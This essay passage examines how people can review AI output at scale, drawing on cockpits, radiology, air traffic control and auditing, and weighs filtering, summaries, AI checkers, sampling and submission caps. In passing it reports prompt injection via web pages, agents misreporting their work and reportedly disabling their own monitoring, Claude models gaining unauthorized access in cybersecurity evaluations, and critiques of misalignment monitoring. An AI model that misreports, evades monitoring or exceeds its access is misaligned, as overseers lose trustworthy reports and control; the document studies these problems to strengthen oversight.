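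Most AI output can't be checked this way. Mathematicians can hand over a proof for checking because fixed rules determine whether each step is valid. Programmers can do something similar for the parts of a program whose behavior they can specify exactly. But nobody can formally define what makes a hiring plan fair or a diagnosis wise, so a reviewer who can't judge the content has no narrower question to judge instead. This problem didn't arise in the cockpit studies because the pilots always understood what a track was.

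### Deception by an enemy and by the machine

Pilots expect an enemy to try to deceive them by jamming radar, releasing decoys or sending back false echoes that look like aircraft. Outsiders can deceive AI systems too. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them may follow them instead of its user's request. In this respect the cockpit is a good and fairly encouraging precedent, because fusion is itself a defense. Fooling radar and infrared sensors at once is harder than fooling either alone.

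But a pilot doesn't have to wonder whether the radar is misreporting its own behavior. AI agents sometimes misreport theirs. OpenAI disclosed one such case, a false denial to a user, in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Such a report can mislead a reviewer whether or not there is anything like intent behind it. For oversight, it matters more whether misreports happen at random or mostly when something has gone wrong.

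Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks. If its reports mention 90% of these violations and miss the rest by chance, a clean report lowers the probability of a violation from 1% to about 0.1%. If its reports leave out 90% of the violations, the probability after a clean report is:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%

The reviewer learns almost nothing from reading the report. The second agent's reports are also accurate more than 99% of the time, because most tasks involve no violation, so its track record would look excellent.

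Sensor fusion weights sources by their expected error, so it can't correct for an agent whose reports are wrong mainly when something has gone wrong with the task. Such an agent would get a high weight because of its many accurate reports on tasks where nothing went wrong. Questioning the agent may not help either. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions, which worked well for some of their participants, would probably fail against a model that was good at deceiving people.

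A reviewer in this position needs evidence beyond the agent's own account, such as a record kept by separate software or the changed files themselves. Checking that evidence is the closest equivalent to pointing another sensor at a doubtful track, but it works only if the agent can't alter the record. The pilots in the cockpit studies needed no such safeguard against their own equipment. The Patriot mislabeled the Tornado because its criteria were too broad. Engineers could find and correct that fault, and the system's next label didn't depend on what the crew was likely to check.

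Ordinary mistakes are probably still much more common than misreports of this kind. Reviewers who treated every report as a possible deception would use up their time on honest ones. The evidence from cockpits doesn't show how much suspicion is worth the time it takes.

### Would another profession be a better precedent?

Radiology is the best comparison for the review of finished outputs. The radiologist looks at an unchanging image, alone or with a colleague, and decides whether to accept an AI system's suggestion. Biopsies and later scans often reveal who was right, so researchers can count missed cancers instead of relying on self-reported workload. The resulting evidence includes planted-error experiments and a large randomized trial, and the public literature on fighters has nothing comparable. Gaube and colleagues use radiology as their running example, in which a radiologist corrects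 individual results and a clinical safety officer watches for patterns across many patients.

Radiologists are also better placed to check an AI system's work than the typical reviewer, because they see the raw scan, look for a limited set of findings and could have read it themselves. A lawyer who reviews an AI system's statistical analysis may have none of these advantages.

Air traffic control is the only precedent with a working number for human capacity. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets an alert level for each sector of high-altitude airspace. The standard starting value is one aircraft for every 36 seconds that flights spend in the sector on average, up to a maximum of 18. If flights take nine minutes to cross, the level is 15. When forecasts exceed the level, supervisors consider delaying or rerouting flights, or dividing the sector between more controllers. The level is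 not a proven limit on what controllers can handle, but the EU's AI Act has no comparable figure. A company running AI agents could apply the same principle and slow them down before reviewers fall behind. However, controllers deal with pilots who cooperate, use standard phrases and file their routes in advance, and aircraft positions are far easier to check than an agent's reasoning.

When an AI agent may misreport its own work, the best comparison for its reviewer is a financial auditor, not a pilot. A company prepares its own accounts and may have reasons to make them look better than they are, so auditors seek outside evidence, such as asking banks directly how much money the company holds. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had for years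 relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking the bank. A reviewer who relies on an agent's summary of its own work runs a similar risk.

Auditors also decide how much risk they will accept before they decide how much to check. A simplified version of their planning model multiplies the chance that an error occurs, the chance that the company's own controls miss it and the chance that the auditor misses it too. Suppose 5% of an AI system's outputs are bad and automated tests miss 40% of those. If an organization will accept one bad output in 1,000, its reviewers can miss at most 5% of the bad outputs that reach them (0.001 / (0.05 × 0.4)). No reviewers in the planted-error studies came near that, so the organization would have to improve the tests or use the system for something less risky. The multiplication assumes that tests and reviewers miss different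 things, so the real requirement may be stricter.

Audits often fall short too. In 2023, inspectors from the US audit regulator found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower, and weak evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. An accounting firm has weeks to examine one company's accounts for the year, and detailed rules to judge them by, while a user may have dozens of an agent's requests to approve in a morning.

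The best precedent therefore depends on the task. Radiology is the closest match for checking finished outputs, and audit for examining decisions afterwards or dealing with a source that may mislead. Air traffic control shows how to limit the flow of work. The cockpit remains the best match for a person who directs several agents through a machine's summary while doing a demanding job of their own. Audit is also the closest match for work beyond the reviewer's competence. Auditors who can't judge an item themselves bring in an actuary or a valuation specialist, which works only if one is available.

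## Ways to relieve the reviewer and what each costs

An organization whose reviewers can't keep up can hire more, but a steadily growing load eventually uses up the extra capacity. It can also change what reaches each reviewer. Software can pick out the risky items, summarize them or check them first, and managers can have people review only a sample or slow the work down at its source. These changes all save attention, but each lets through some errors that a careful reader with enough time might have caught.

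### Filtering and ranking by risk

A filter scores each output for risk and sends only the highest-scoring ones to a person. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) decides how closely to review code mainly by what would happen if it failed, and also by how long it will last and how many people need to understand it. He lets AI agents sort his own queue of proposed changes.

Filtering can help reviewers catch many more bad outputs. The earlier team receives 300 outputs a day and has time to check 60. If three of the 300 are bad and reviewers catch 80% of the bad outputs they check, picking 60 at random will catch 16% of the bad outputs on average. If a filter gets 90% of the bad outputs into the 60 they check, they will catch 72%. The filter also raises the share of bad outputs in the queue from 1% to 4.5%, which should help because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

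With the filter, one in ten bad outputs never reaches a person, however good the reviewers are. These misses are also hard to discover. Only about one in 800 of the outputs the filter sets aside is bad, so a reviewer who checked ten of them a day would find a mistake about once every 100 working days. Managers could easily decide long before then that the filter was safe.

An AI agent that searches records for a reviewer can miss relevant ones. This happened to Anthropic in 2026, when it looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident.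 Staff came across that set in August while gathering files for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 150,000 hours to read those 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic had little choice but to filter. The earlier search went wrong because of what it left out, and Anthropic learned this only because people reassembled the files for another purpose.

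The F-35's threat file carries the same risk, since the jet can hide or mislabel a radar that the file doesn't describe. A filter could instead dim items without hiding them, as the Navy experiment did with less threatening aircraft. A review queue could also keep its low-risk items visible, although a reviewer can learn much less from glancing at a contract than from glancing at a dimmed aircraft.

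Even a very good filter won't keep up forever. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, a filter that permanently removes 95% of it will delay the return to the original load by 11.4 years. Meanwhile, the number of unread outputs also grows by 30% a year.

### Summaries with a way back to the record

A summary gives the reviewer less to read for each item but doesn't reduce the number of items. Like the fused display, it also hides the evidence for its conclusions. Designers have tried to address this by showing the machine's confidence estimates and by letting people open the underlying data.

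Showing pilots a computer aid's uncertainty helped them in a flight simulator. In an experiment John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006, 30 instructor pilots flew approaches in icing conditions with an imperfect aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half could see its current confidence. Those who saw its current confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to switch to another response when their first wasn't working.

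Similar warnings can help people who use AI answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with answers from what appeared to be an AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but," participants agreed with them less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

A confidence display can help only if the system's confidence falls when it is wrong. If the system reports high confidence in a wrong answer, the display directs the reviewer's attention away from the error. A system that reports low confidence in everything is no more useful, because its warnings don't show the reviewer where to look.

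Explanations have a mixed record. Some of the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were also shown which parts of a chest X-ray the AI model had relied on. With the biased model, this improved their accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people solving mazes with an AI system's help relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made the answers much easier to check. Linking a claim to the one log entry behind it makes checking easier in this way, but linking it to a log of 400 actions barely helps.

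The clearest measurement of what the record adds comes from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements, using a tool that showed one line at a time. Researchers varied how many lines the model could look up and gave it 25 defective drafts at each limit.

| Lines the reviewer could look up | Defective drafts caught |
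|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without the record, the reviewer caught nothing, probably because a wrong figure in a tidy draft looks like any other figure. The first lookup helped about as much as four later ones because the reviewer chose it well, picking the defective line about twice as often as a random lookup would. A reviewer with little time can therefore gain a lot by checking a few well-chosen claims against the source.

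People may do worse, because a model doesn't get bored and this one had been given a tool for the job. People can also look at evidence without taking it in. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2012) had participants run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and some followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening the readings that contradicted it. An organization could require reviewers to open the record for its riskiest items, but that uses up some of the time the summary saved and can't make reviewers think about what they see.

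### AI that checks AI

An AI checker can read every output more closely than people have time to, and companies already use such checkers widely. According to GitHub figures that Osmani cites, more than one in five code reviews on the platform involve an agent.

Scientific papers are a good test because researchers can plant errors in them and count how many a checker finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the best single model catching 71.6% of planted errors and the models together catching 83.3%.

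AI checkers vary widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested them on 357 errors planted in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Three of the strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while two freely available models that developers had tuned to review machine learning papers caught less than 3% of all errors, even in that field. An organization that relied on either of those two would have a review of every paper but almost no protection against errors.

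People and AI also notice different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, human reviewers focused on broad concerns, while the AI systems listed many technical ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through a paper's code and finding discrepancies. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that AI was better only at checking the code.

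More checkers also produce more false alarms. Litvak didn't count these, so the 93 errors might have come with a handful of false alarms or hundreds. If five checkers each wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will flag about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). For the 990 good outputs in the earlier example, false alarms would rise from about 50 to 224, all of which a person would have to sort through. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics caught more bugs than people working alone but also invented some. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did by itself.

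A checker can also find an error and still approve the output. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong changes, even though it had named the defect in 16 of them. Human reviewers who saw only the rejected changes would have missed those 16 findings. Routing changes by the comments as well as the verdict would have brought the findings to them, but would also have given them more to read.

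#### When author and checker make the same mistake

In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven errors. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Adding more checkers of the same kind would probably not have helped. The experts in *EduPanel* also found missing items harder to catch than false ones, so a person reading after the AI can't be relied on to catch omissions. A checklist of what each paper must contain might work better than another reader.

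The risk of shared errors is greatest when the same model writes and checks. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models acting as judges preferred their own answers. This preference was mostly justified, because models that give better answers also judge better, but it did harm on questions the models had got wrong. The same review cites Richter and Papadakis (2026), who found that models given an ambiguous task can settle on the same wrong reading. If the writer and the checker misread a request in the same way, the checker will approve code that correctly carries out the wrong task.

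The pooled results suggest that different models miss only some of the same errors. In Litvak's test, the other systems found 22 of the 29 errors the best one missed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the other models found only about 41% of what the best one missed. A checker from a different developer is therefore worth having, but multiplying the two checkers' error rates would wrongly treat them as independent.

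*Flow-by-Flow* objects more broadly that an AI checker must itself be verified when a person is accountable for the result. That is true, but verification doesn't require repeating every check. An organization can plant errors and measure how many the checker finds, much as a laboratory calibrates a scale without weighing every sample twice. This measurement covers only the kinds of error that people thought to plant.

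#### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Monitoring an AI system for misbehavior is harder to evaluate than checking papers, because nobody has a complete list of what to look for. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models acting on aims their developers didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

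They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described its review as relatively lightweight, so it assessed the evidence but did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the process changed none of METR's conclusions. The finding about the withheld examples is the most useful part for others who rely on AI monitoring, because readers of the public report could not have discovered it themselves. If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, the same monitoring will offer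 less reassurance as models improve.

### Checking a sample

Reviewers who fall behind end up reading only part of the work, even if nobody planned it that way. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. As their teams used more AI, the number of code changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. With sampling, the organization at least decides deliberately how many outputs to check properly, and it picks them so that it can draw conclusions about the rest.

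Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad and reviewers check a random sample of 300. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad output is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If reviewers recognize only half of the bad outputs they see, the chance that they catch one is:

1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

Reviewers will probably catch nothing in one such sample, but if they check 300 outputs every working day for four weeks, the chance of at least one catch rises to about 95%. If the organization produces 10,000 outputs a day, it will have released about 200 bad ones by then.

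Reviewing a random sample of outputs is enough when errors recur, people can fix them afterwards, and no single error does great harm, as with wrong categories on expense claims. Sampling also takes the least reviewing of any way to estimate an error rate. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 randomly chosen outputs, the organization can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs are bad, or fewer than 2% if reviewers recognize only half of the bad outputs.

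Reviewing a sample is unlikely to catch a rare catastrophic error. Suppose one output in 100,000 would wipe out a hospital's records. A sample of 300 from those outputs has a 0.3% chance of including it, and reviewers who recognize half of the bad outputs would have a 0.15% chance of catching it. Even if they read all 100,000, they would catch it only half the time. The records may also be gone before anyone audits the sample. For this kind of error, it makes more sense to deny the system permission to delete the records, or to require approval for each deletion.

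Weighting the sample toward risky outputs helps if the risk score is good. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are bad and a risk score puts eight of them among the 1,000 riskiest. Reviewers who take 200 of their 300 items from that group have about a 57% chance of catching at least one bad output, compared with 14% for a purely random sample. But their chance of catching at least one of the other two falls from 3% to about 1%. Reviewers need the random part of the sample to discover that the score is wrong, so cutting it too far hides the filter's mistakes again.

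Sampling has only a partial counterpart in the cockpit. The F-35's scheduler gives low-priority tracks less sensor time, which is a kind of weighted sampling, but it can return to a neglected track later in the same flight, whereas an AI output left out of the sample may never be reviewed. A pilot also could not deal with enemy missiles by checking only a random tenth of them.

### Slowing the flow

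Of these remedies, only limiting how much work enters review leaves enough time for each item. Air traffic controllers can do this by delaying flights to keep a sector within its alert level, but pilots in combat can't control how many enemies they face at once.

arXiv, the preprint server, tried a limit in October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains the reasoning. Before AI, the effort of writing papers limited how many one person could submit, and volunteer moderators stepped in only when someone went far beyond that. In September 2026 the site received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what is reasonable.

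arXiv now limits each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once, according to Gault (2026). It had already stopped accepting most review and position papers in computer science in 2025. From January 2026 it required new authors to be endorsed by an existing author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This rise doesn't prove that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and one month is a short trial. The cap also applies to each person, not to the total, so if 25,000 people each submit two papers, arXiv receives 50,000 without anyone breaking the rule.

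The cap was partly aimed at a small group. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault's outlet that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Stopping them could help moderators a great deal while barely changing the number of submissions, so moderators' hours and backlog would be better tests of the cap than the submission count.

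The cap burdens honest authors. Rejected papers count toward the limit, as Avasthi (2026) points out, so one misjudged submission can use up half a month's allowance. She objects that human bandwidth, rather than how much science people are doing, now determines how much enters the record each month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the submitter, so large collaborations can spread their papers among colleagues, but someone working alone can't.

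Avasthi's objection is fair, but moderators' time already limited how many papers they could check properly. Without a cap, the shortage of time causes longer delays or more careless checks. A cap makes the shortage visible and shifts some of the burden to submitters, including many who did nothing to cause it.

#### Pricing the reviewer's time

Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* goes further by proposing to charge for the review time a submission is likely to take, which software would estimate without anyone having to judge the quality of the content. For a patent application, the software would count things like claims, pages and cited references, and divide each count by the usual number in that field. It would raise any ratio below 1 to 1 and, in the simplest version, multiply the ratios. An application twice as large as usual in three respects would score 8, while an ordinary one would score 1.

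Submissions that exceed a threshold, or a person's allowance, would have to go through a slower route, where a verified person must spend their own time waiting for each one. Naito rejects fees for this purpose because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other applicants. A separate cap limits reviewers' total time, for example to 100 hours a week.

Such a cap can guarantee that reviewers work no more than 100 hours a week in total, but not that applicants get an answer soon. If demand already fills the cap and grows by 30% a year, reviewers can take only about 27% of submissions after five years (1/1.3⁵). The rest must be turned away or join a growing backlog. The proposal replaces hidden careless reviews with a visible queue, which is easier to argue about but may still be intolerable for someone waiting for a patent or a court date.

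Naito's simulation suggests that the scheme would provide a median of three more years than strengthening review alone. The simulation uses assumed numbers, and in most simulated cases the scheme has no advantage if its effect on load fades within about six years. Experience with patent fees suggests that the effect might fade. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Specifications, whose length costs applicants almost nothing, have been getting longer for two decades. Naito scores several features at once to make such substitution harder, but expects AI tools to get better at it.

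A company can run fewer agents, but in the example where the reviewer has time to check only 60 of 300 outputs, that would mean giving up 80% of the output. Most companies will therefore want to combine a limit on agents with filtering or sampling.

### How an organization can tell whether its review is real

An organization can use all these remedies and still not know whether its reviewers are catching anything. A signature on each item shows only that somebody signed it. Several other records are more informative, though people can misread all of them.

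| What to record | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Most approvals take far less time than a proper check | An open window doesn't mean that someone is reading |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers miss many, or miss more late in a shift | Real errors may be of other kinds |
| Override rate | It is the same for good and bad outputs | A low rate is normal when the AI is good |
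| Use of the underlying record | Reviewers rarely go beyond the summary | People can open a record without taking it in |
| Unreviewed share and backlog | Both keep rising | Rushed approvals make both look better |
| Later reversals | People often undo approved items | Nobody may have noticed the worst errors |

Planted errors are the most useful of these because the organization knows the right answer. Airports already insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners see. The test needs a fair number of planted errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. With one planted error per reviewer per day, a team of ten would reach 200 in four weeks.

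Planted errors take reviewers' time, and someone has to remove every one before the output goes out. They should also resemble the mistakes the AI system makes. Typos are easy to plant and find, so a team that plants only typos will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The test should also include omissions, because people and AI checkers often miss them.

The override rate is informative when the organization measures it separately for good and bad outputs. A single overall figure, like the 93% approval rate in Claude Code, could come from a careful reviewer or from one who picks at random.

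The best benchmark for time per item is a trial in which a few experts check typical outputs without time pressure. The organization can record how long they take and how many planted errors they find, then compare everyday review on both measures. Average times can hide rushed reviews, because a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on one item and ten seconds on each of the next 19 still averages more than a minute per item.

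*Flow-by-Flow* suggests using such records to set reviewers' workloads. For each type of task, the institution plots daily workload against missed defects and later reversals, and keeps the load safely below the point where errors start to rise. It repeats the planted-error test from time to time in case that point has moved.
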